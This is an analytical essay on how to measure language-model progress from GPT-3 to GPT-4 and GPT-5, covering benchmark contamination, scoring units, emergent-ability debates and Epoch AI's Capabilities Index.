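$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

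Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its training compute, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c*ₑ marks the level of compute at which models start to beat guessing. α is the rate at which accuracy then rises, and ε is random noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same training compute.

The newer models initially led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. All the models were then fine-tuned on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and tested again. The lead fell to about half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal, some of them from the level of guessing, while the newer ones had gained much less, as one would expect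 if they had already had most of this kind of training.

The researchers also reproduced the advantage using only older models. Those given practice training for the tests led the rest by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When all the models received this training, the lead again disappeared.

A further experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separates the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. MMLU usually shows the model a list of lettered options, whereas ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored without a list, by taking whichever answer text the model rates as most probable. Scored this way, newer and older models with the same compute did about equally well on ARC and HellaSwag. When the researchers added lettered options to the same questions, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. Memorised questions can't easily explain a lead that depends on the layout. Scoring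 MMLU without the list reduced the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1. They concluded that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

This result may not apply to GPT-4. The experiment needs models that researchers can fine-tune themselves, so the 56 models did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Many of the "older" models came out after GPT-4. θ also compares models with equal compute, so the adjustment does not change any gains a model gets from using more compute.

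### Which gains shrink more?

Contamination explains little of the measured gain in either period on the benchmarks that anyone has checked, but it becomes more likely as a benchmark ages. HumanEval's problems were new in 2021, but a quarter of them matched GPT-4's training data. If leaked questions distort the comparison, they probably favour GPT-4 over the models of 2020 and 2021, though not necessarily over GPT-3.5.

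Training on example tasks before the test matters more, and it affected the years before 2023 unevenly. On GLUE, each model was trained on the same labelled examples before the test, much as in the experiment of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, so the gain from GPT-1 to BERT needs no correction. The 31-point rise on MMLU from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM needs correction because only Flan-PaLM had been trained on other example tasks. Measuring from UnifiedQA, which had also had such training, reduces the rise by about five points. Comparing GPT-3 with U-PaLM, which relied on few-shot prompting alone, reduces it by nearly as much. The correction is approximate because these models also differ in size and pretraining data.

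The gain in competition mathematics is probably more likely to reflect familiarity with the test. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems helped PaLM but not Minerva, and the older and newer models in the later experiment showed the same pattern. Some of Minerva's lead over PaLM may therefore come from practice that PaLM could have gotten through a modest amount of fine-tuning.

No equivalent comparison exists for GPT-4. Its gain on GSM8K is the most doubtful, because GPT-4 was trained on problems from that benchmark's training set. If GPT-4 had the same advantage over GPT-3.5 from training on similar questions as the newer open models had over the older ones, its 16-point gain on MMLU would shrink to about nine points, a much larger proportional cut than the one to the earlier rise. I think this overstates the effect, because such training helped most where a model had started near the level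 of guessing, and GPT-3.5 already scored 70%. Training on multiple-choice questions also can't explain the gain on HumanEval, which has none, though training on similar programs might.

The correction to the earlier MMLU rise is therefore better documented, and the GPT-4 step is more uncertain relative to its size. Settling this would require giving GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 base model the same practice before testing them, but OpenAI has not released either model's weights.

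## Does the answer change with the unit and the choice of benchmark?

On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, Flan-PaLM 75.2% and GPT-4 86.4%. In percentage points, the gain from Flan-PaLM to GPT-4 (11.2) was about a third of the gain from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM (31.3). But GPT-4 could have gained at most 24.8 points over Flan-PaLM, and points near the top of a scale may be harder to gain than points in the middle. Other units account for this, and one of them can make GPT-4's gain the larger one.

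### One test in three units

The simplest alternative is to count wrong answers. GPT-3 got 56.1% of the questions wrong, Flan-PaLM 24.8% and GPT-4 13.6%. Errors fell by 56% from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM and by 45% from Flan-PaLM to GPT-4, so the two steps are much closer in size than when measured in percentage points.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. For a score *s* between 0 and 1,

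$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

GPT-4 gets about 6.4 answers right for each one it gets wrong, which gives a log-odds of 1.85. Flan-PaLM's is 1.11 and GPT-3's is −0.25, so the gain is 1.35 from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM and 0.74 from Flan-PaLM to GPT-4. The case for using log-odds rests on the assumption that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption and uses the curve to put many benchmarks on one scale. For a single benchmark, the curve makes capability equal to the log-odds of the score. A rise from 50% to 55% then counts as 0.20, and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75.

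| Step on MMLU | Percentage points | Fall in errors | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM | 31.3 | 56% | 1.35 |
| Flan-PaLM to GPT-4 | 11.2 | 45% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 26.1 | 47% | 1.09 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 16.4 | 55% | 1.00 |

With Flan-PaLM as the baseline, the earlier gain is larger in all three units, even if the earlier period starts from UnifiedQA's 48.9% instead of GPT-3's score. With GPT-3.5 as the baseline, the earlier gain is clearly larger in points and slightly larger in log-odds, but GPT-4 removed a larger share of the remaining errors.

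The comparison changes when the gains are divided by the time between releases. The next table shows the compound annual fall in errors, dating GPT-3.5 to March 2022.

| Step on MMLU | Months | Points per year | Fall in errors per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM | 29 | 13.0 | 29% | 0.56 |
| Flan-PaLM to GPT-4 | 5 | 26.9 | 76% | 1.78 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 22 | 14.2 | 29% | 0.60 |
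| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 | 16.4 | 55% | 1.00 |

The step to GPT-4 is faster in every unit and from both baselines, and dating GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT's release would make it faster still. The five-month figures are not very reliable, though, because GPT-4 had already finished training when Google published Flan-PaLM. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is more reliable, and there the step to GPT-4 is slightly faster in points and considerably faster in the other two units.

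The best unit depends on the purpose. Points show how many more questions a model can answer. The fall in errors matters more to someone who has to check and correct a model's answers, since half as many errors means roughly half as much correcting. Log-odds are useful for comparing gains in different parts of the scale, but they become unstable near 0% and 100%. GPT-3's score of 0% on the HumanEval programming test has no finite log-odds. GPT-4's gain over it would be 5.8 if GPT-3 had solved one of the 164 problems, but 4.2 if it had solved five.

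### Guessing and wrong answer keys

The calculation above treats 0% as the bottom of the scale and 100% as the top, and neither is quite right for MMLU. Guessing alone scores about 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

On this assumption, GPT-3 answered 25% of the questions without guessing, GPT-3.5 60%, Flan-PaLM 67% and GPT-4 82%. The assumption is crude because a model can also rule out one or two options and guess among the rest.

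Correcting for guessing increases every gain in points by a third and leaves the percentage fall in errors unchanged. Gains in log-odds change more, because GPT-3 scored close to the level of guessing. With Flan-PaLM as the baseline, the gain from GPT-3 to the baseline becomes 1.79 and the gain from the baseline to GPT-4 becomes 0.80. With GPT-3.5 as the baseline, they become 1.49 and 1.10. The near-tie between GPT-3.5's gain and GPT-4's in uncorrected log-odds therefore came partly from counting GPT-3's lucky guesses.

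Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect. Even a perfect model loses marks on questions where the key is wrong, so models near the top are better than their scores suggest. Epoch AI corrects for guessing and for known errors before combining benchmarks, and the correction for errors can be large. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a model that scored 30% on those tiers had solved more than half of the problems it could have solved.

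OpenAI's o3 has scored 93% on MMLU, so the benchmark's ceiling can't be far below that unless o3 had memorised some of the errors in the answer key. If the ceiling is 93%, avoidable errors fell by 64% from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM and by 63% from Flan-PaLM to GPT-4, which almost eliminates the earlier period's lead in that unit. In log-odds, corrected for both guessing and the ceiling, the earlier period still leads, with a gain of 1.99 compared with 1.19.

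### Tests that current models fail

Researchers usually build a new benchmark because models have nearly solved the old ones, which is why they built SuperGLUE and MMLU. A chart of scores on either benchmark starts low, regardless of what models could already do. Joining such charts end to end makes it look as if models could do almost nothing at the start of each period.

Some benchmarks even target a particular model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, were chosen adversarially against GPT-3. No GPT-3 model did better than chance on it. DeepMind's largest Gopher model beat chance by more than 20 points, but some of its advantage over GPT-3 may be because the questions weren't chosen to defeat Gopher.

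This kind of selection can raise scores even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model answers each question in a large pool correctly half the time. Researchers run it once, keep only the questions it got wrong, and publish them as a new test on which the model scores 0%. If they run the same model again, it scores about 50%. Real benchmark builders rarely filter questions so mechanically, but any test that selects for one model's failures exaggerates the next model's progress to some extent.

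A benchmark registers progress only while models score in its middle range. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable, and that two strong recent models would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande. Models scored in the middle range of MMLU for the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is one reason the step to GPT-4 looks so clear on that benchmark.

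### The same comparison, one generation later

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the press compared its gain over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, and the conclusion depended largely on the choice of benchmark. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that a *New Scientist* writer found GPT-5's gain smaller on many benchmarks. His examples were MMLU, where GPT-4 gained 42 points and GPT-5 added only a few more, and HumanEval, where GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

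Obsolete replied that a model starting at 86% can't gain another 42 points. It pointed to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, on which GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. The unit matters as much as the benchmark here. On HumanEval, GPT-4 gained 67 points over GPT-3, while GPT-5 gained 26 over GPT-4. But GPT-5 removed 80% of its predecessor's errors, compared with 67% for GPT-4. On MMLU, o3's lead over GPT-4 is only 6.6 points, but in log-odds it is 0.74, the same as GPT-4's lead over Flan-PaLM.

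Epoch AI published a more careful comparison in 2025. It looked for benchmarks that researchers had cited widely in each period, and particularly for ones on which the earlier model struggled, because it wanted to capture how large the progress had seemed at the time. It used one set of benchmarks for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and another for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, since most of the tests on which GPT-3 had scored above trivial levels were saturated before GPT-5 appeared. It found dramatic improvements in both steps. (The length of the tasks that models could complete also rose by similar factors, 36-fold and then 25-fold.)

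Epoch AI acknowledges this method's limits. The selection was subjective, and the gains are in raw percentage points, which undervalue progress near the top of the scale. Epoch also had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the newer benchmarks. It substituted a June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and the hardest MATH problems, and a much-improved April 2024 version for Mock AIME (a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier). If those versions were better than the original, the true gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the comparison shows.

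The selection of benchmarks is a more serious limit than the missing scores. If both sets consist of tests that the earlier model failed and the later one had a reasonable chance of passing, both steps will look large, so the comparison can't show which was larger. It is still good evidence that progress didn't stop after GPT-4, because models no better than GPT-4 would have kept failing the newer tests. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 86% on GPQA Diamond and 91% on Mock AIME, so those benchmarks leave little room to measure the next improvement.

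### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

How each answer is scored can also make progress look faster than it was. This became central to a dispute over emergent abilities, which Wei and colleagues defined as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In their typical case, a model's score stays near chance as training compute increases, then rises steeply past some threshold, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict the rise.

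"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results from an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. LaMDA, a Google model family, showed the same pattern, but its scores rose at about 10²³ FLOP.

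Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring created most of these jumps. A sum earns a mark only if every part of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent of one another, its chance of getting a five-token answer entirely right is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^5$$

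The next table raises *p* in equal steps.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 2 | 7.8% |
| 80% | 1 | 32.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The middle column improves by one token per row, while the last column stays close to zero for two rows and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.03% will almost always score exactly zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent, but the curve has the right shape.

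"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of scoring method. It took answers from GPT-3 models of different sizes and changed only how they were scored. When the score was the number of tokens that had to be changed to correct each answer, performance improved fairly steadily with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-bench involved either exact matching or multiple-choice marking. Finally, it produced apparently emergent abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them as all or nothing.

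The formula fits some well-known results on three-digit addition quite well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answer consists of three independent digits, the chance of getting each digit right rises from 22% to 43% to 93%. That is about 19 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so the apparent leap to 80% can be explained without a sudden change in the model. However, three models are too few to show what happened between them.

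### The replies

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in 2022. They granted that exact matching could hide gradual gains on long answers, but pointed out that it couldn't explain jumps on tasks with short ones. The word-sense task that GPT-3 had failed, for example, has yes-or-no answers. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design caused the failure, but PaLM, which has the same basic design, did better than chance once Google had scaled it up to 540 billion parameters.

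Wei later replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often need exact answers. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is not much use. He also noted that some tasks, including turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, still show a jump when answers get partial credit. He wrote that a smoother score would matter a great deal if it let researchers predict the jump in exact answers, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it did.

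Wei is right that a steady improvement in the number of correct digits can produce a sudden improvement in usefulness. But that doesn't make the jump evidence of a sudden change inside the model, which Schaeffer and colleagues disputed. Their point matters more for comparing generations of models, because a leap from near zero on an all-or-nothing test may follow a long series of gains that the test couldn't detect.

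Berti and colleagues are more sceptical of the rescoring itself. In their example, a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also argue that a threshold in the BIG-bench analysis was too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, well below the threshold of 100.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives stronger evidence for real thresholds. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared each one's test scores with its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Whatever the model's size, MMLU scores stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to around 2.2, then began to climb. The threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave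 to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong. But scores climbed gradually after the threshold, and on eight of the twelve benchmarks they improved from the start. The experiment shows that some abilities begin late, but not that they arrive suddenly.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation from long sums, because the model often answers with a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the probability that models give to the incorrect options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong one 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong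 because the wrong option is now the more probable of the two, even though the probability of the right answer has doubled.

The researchers studied this effect across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On the harder part of ARC, a science test, the probability that models assigned to the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers compared this probability with those of the wrong options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

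In the 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues removed LaMDA's jumps by using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. In the later work, the Brier score did almost nothing to restore predictability, because it still depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. A metric that shows smooth gains after the fact evidently doesn't always make those gains predictable in advance.

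### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Sun and Wang (2025) tested the claim on far more models. According to Berti and colleagues, they analysed two collections of open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But averaging over so many different models could hide jumps that happen at different sizes in each family.

A study by Zhao and others (2026), also described in that survey, suggests how this might happen. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on simple counting and addition tasks, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, most models had either learned the task or failed to learn it, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on luck. The split remained in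 a related experiment on MMLU questions when the researchers used a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring but also reports discontinuities in continuous measures taken inside small models.

Other researchers doubt that benchmark curves can show whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use a stricter standard from the study of complex systems, under which an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself in a way that allows a simpler account of its behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have not been tested against that standard. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another possibility, that larger models are mainly better at learning from examples in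 the prompt. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents both the original claim and the objection to it.

The small-model experiments make it hard to attribute every jump to scoring. They provide little direct evidence about GPT-4, since nobody outside OpenAI can train hundreds of copies of it. The scoring effect is easier to see in the benchmarks compared here. GPT-3 could write simple programs, but HumanEval's all-or-nothing marking gave it 0%. Codex and code-davinci-002 scored in between, so the rise to GPT-4's 67% was much less sudden than a chart with only GPT-3 and GPT-4 would suggest.

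GSM8K's word problems show a similar but smaller distortion. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 76.0% for GPT-3.5 and 91.1% for GPT-4, a difference of 15 points. If a typical problem takes four equally difficult steps, the chance of getting each step right rose from 93.4% to 97.7%, or about four points. The percentage fall in errors is nearly the same either way, at 63% for whole problems and 65% for single steps. It is therefore a steadier unit than percentage points for tests with long answers and few mistakes.

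## On one scale for all benchmarks, was GPT-4 ahead of the trend?

On a single benchmark, the size of GPT-4's gain depends on where earlier models fell in that benchmark's range. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids having to choose one benchmark by combining many into a single score for each model. GPT-4 scored about five points above the trend line for its release date. GPT-3.5 had been even further above the line a year earlier, so the index doesn't show GPT-4 departing from the pace of progress at the time.

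### Comparing models that never took the same test

The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that each model *m* has a single capability *C*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's score on the benchmark is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Exam boards use a similar approach, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

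In a small example, model A has taken only an old test, model C only a new one, and model B both.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 4 |

Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1. A scored 50% on the old test, so its capability is 0. B scored 88% on the old test, which has log-odds of about 2, so its capability is about 2. B's 12% on the new test has log-odds of about −2, so the new test's difficulty is about 4. C scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also about 4. A and C got the same percentage on different tests, but C is about 4 units ahead. The formula also predicts that A would score about 2% on the new test and C about 98% on the old one.

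The result in this example depends on the assumed slopes. If the new test had a slope of 0.5, B's 12% would put the test 4 units above B instead of 2, and C's capability would be 6. Determining the slope requires several models with scores on both tests, not just one, so estimates for any period with few such models are imprecise.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched all the scores. Only differences between capabilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't automatically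 rate newer models higher.

The ECI shifts and stretches this scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, their capabilities are 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to 125.0, close to the 125.8 that Epoch AI later published from a somewhat different set of scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index uses a Bayesian version of the calculation, which produces a range of plausible values for each model.

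Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. How much a gain raises a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a 7-point ECI gain should raise a model's score from 50% to about 64%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same gain should raise it from 50% to about 81%.

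### The step to GPT-4

The standard index leaves out models from before 2023 because few of them have enough benchmark scores. To study longer trends, Epoch AI relaxed its rules and extended the index back to December 2021. Of the models in the table, Google built GLaM, and Microsoft and Nvidia jointly built Megatron-Turing NLG.

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
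| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9 to 127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 111.0 | 89.9 to 116.4 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9 to 118.8 |
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | 121.9 | 109.3 to 124.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |

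To estimate the trend, Epoch AI used only the 17 models that set a new record when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, and chose the date of the bend that best matched the data. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year (range 6 to 11) until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that.

GPT-4 scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5, which came out 12 months earlier, slightly less than the 8.3 points predicted by the trend. It scored 11.2 points higher than PaLM, which came out 11 months earlier, compared with a predicted gain of just under 8. The gain over PaLM equals about 12 points a year, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. PaLM never held the record, because GPT-3.5 has a higher score and a release date three weeks earlier in the index. So GPT-4's gain was roughly normal for the frontier as a whole, but large compared with the best that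 OpenAI's rivals had published.

A trend line calculated from the published slopes and scores is at 120.5 on the day of GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 was 5.3 points above it. The line reaches GPT-4's score in early November 2023, so GPT-4 was nearly eight months ahead of the trend. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 was 6.5 points above the line when it came out. OpenAI was therefore already ahead of the trend before GPT-4, and its lead shrank slightly with GPT-4.

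A straight line is a crude summary of this period, however. Only six of the 17 record holders came out before the bend, and GPT-4 is one of them, so it helps set the trend it is measured against. From Gopher to GPT-4, the record rose by 21.8 points in 15 months, or about 17 a year. From GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the next record holder, it rose by 0.8 points in almost a year. The 8.3-point rate is an average of a very fast stretch before GPT-4 and a nearly flat one after it.

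Most of the rapid gain came before GPT-4. The record rose by 14.6 points in just over three months between Gopher and GPT-3.5, twice as much as it rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

That jump is suspiciously abrupt. InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3, scored only 104.6 in January 2022, seven weeks before the date the index gives for GPT-3.5. OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for a series of models, so some of the scores may belong to later versions. If the score describes the model behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, GPT-4's 7.2-point gain came in three and a half months, about three times the trend rate. Results on the programming test HumanEval give some support to the earlier date. On that test, code-davinci-002, a 2022 model that most accounts place in the GPT-3.5 family, scored 47.0%, almost the same as the 48.1% OpenAI later listed for GPT-3.5.

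### How reliable are the scores?

The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 overlap by more than seven points, which is more than the gap between their scores. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG extends above GPT-4's score. Epoch AI warns against relying on individual values from before 2023.

GPT-4 was the stronger model despite the overlap, since it beat GPT-3.5 on all seven benchmarks in OpenAI's comparison. The intervals also aren't independent, because each gives a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are both more capable. If the method stretches the lower part of the scale too far, it places both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too low, and the gap between them changes less than either score. The size of that gap is still much less certain than which model was stronger.

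A more concrete reason for doubt is that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored nearly four points below the March version, even though Epoch AI describes it as an incremental update. If the June score is used for GPT-4, the gain over GPT-3.5 shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.2. The two versions were probably scored on different sets of benchmarks, because Epoch AI couldn't find the March version's results on some newer ones. Scores for older models come partly from developers' own reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick results that make their models look good. So the March version's score may be too high, and the decline by June may not be real.

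A more recent Epoch AI calculation uses data from September 2026 and includes no models from before 2023. It allows a comparison between versions of similar age and puts the March version of GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval about half as wide as before.

| Versions compared | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 113.0 | 121.9 | 9.0 |
| November 2023 | 118.2 | 126.0 | 7.8 |

Both gaps are close to the original 7.2 points. The individual scores vary by about as much as the gap, but versions released at around the same time stay seven to nine points apart. This makes a gap of that size more believable than it would be from the intervals alone.

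### Did progress slow between GPT-3 and GPT-4?

The extended index goes back only to December 2021, so it can't be used to compare GPT-4's step with the whole period from 2018. Epoch AI chose that cutoff to avoid a gap in the series, having found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called leaving out the older models a mistake, and suggested adding benchmarks that current models have saturated to extend the series further back. The 38 benchmarks in the original paper include SuperGLUE and a few other tests from before 2020, but not GLUE or SQuAD, the main tests of BERT's generation, so there is little to connect those models to later ones.

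Progress may still have slowed, because GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, more than twice the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A LessWrong commenter argued this in 2023, but had only an impression of how much GPT-3 and GPT-4 each improved on the model before it.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are missing from the index, but substitutes allow a rough estimate. InstructGPT, standing in for GPT-3, scored 21.2 points below GPT-4. Cerebras-GPT-13B, a 2023 model with nearly nine times as many parameters as GPT-2, scored 72.9, and GPT-2 was presumably no better. On these figures, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was at least 32 points, larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and took less than half the time. These estimates support the commenter's claim of a slowdown and suggest that it was sharp.

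But the substitutes are poor. The interval for Cerebras-GPT-13B runs from 40 to 89. Meta's OPT-1.3B, the closest model to GPT-2 in size from before 2023, has an interval from 10 to 119, which covers almost the entire range of scores for models up to GPT-4. InstructGPT's score also looks too high for GPT-3, because it is about the same as Gopher's. If GPT-3 deserved that score, the best language models would have made no progress between May 2020 and December 2021. A lower score for GPT-3 would make the step before it smaller and the step after it larger.

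The index suggests that any slowdown had ended well before GPT-4's release. With InstructGPT standing in for GPT-3, all of the gain between GPT-3 and GPT-4 came in the last 15 of the 34 months between them, so the average rate over the whole period is a poor measure of how fast the field was moving in 2022.

A further objection is that the argument depends on product names. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, nearly as long as the wait for GPT-4, and scored 24.2 points higher. In between, nine models from three developers set new records, and GPT-5 beat the last of them, OpenAI's o3-pro, by only 1.3 points. The record rose in small steps for most of that time, but it would look like one large step after a long pause to anyone who followed only the numbered releases. OpenAI similarly released Codex, InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

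These replies weaken the argument from spacing, but they do not show that progress was steady. Showing that would require scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the models of 2020 and 2021 on a common set of tests.

### A year in the lead

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that no later model had led for as long, with OpenAI's o1 second at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

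GPT-4's time in the lead looks less exceptional when compared with its predecessor's. In the extended table, GPT-3.5 led from 15 March 2022 until GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, about two weeks longer than GPT-4 did. If the index has the right date for GPT-3.5, long leads were normal before 2024.

GPT-4's lead also ended by a very narrow margin and could easily have ended earlier. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude 3 Opus scores 0.3 points above GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's November 2023 update, scores 0.2 below it. A slightly higher score for GPT-4 Turbo would have cut the lead to eight months. But GPT-4 Turbo is a version of GPT-4, and OpenAI's lead over other developers is clearer. Google's PaLM 2 scored 114.7 in May 2023, more than 11 points behind GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.9 in December. Nine months after GPT-4's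 release, these rivals were still at about the level of GPT-3.5.

The Decoder suggests two possible explanations for GPT-4's long lead: GPT-4 was an outlier at launch, and competition has become much fiercer since. The pace of the index helps show how much each contributed. From September 2024 the record score rose by about 14 points a year, so a typical lead of seven weeks corresponds to about two points. At that pace, a developer at GPT-3.5's level would have needed about six months to match GPT-4, and one at PaLM's level nearly ten months. GPT-4 would probably still hold the record for the longest lead, though by a smaller margin. Its lead was unusually large, and slow progress over the following year made it last longer.

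### The acceleration after April 2024

The step to GPT-4 looks smaller beside what came later. A gain of 7.2 points in a year is about half the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI finds after April 2024. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same speedup on their original scale, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, also starting in April 2024. Both analyses draw largely on the same benchmark scores, so they don't independently confirm each other.

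The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but its size and date are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the later rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and that the change could have come at any time from three days after GPT-4's release to August 2024. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of the record holders, two lines fit better than one 90% of the time by one common criterion and about 80% by a stricter one. They didn't test a curve that steepens gradually.

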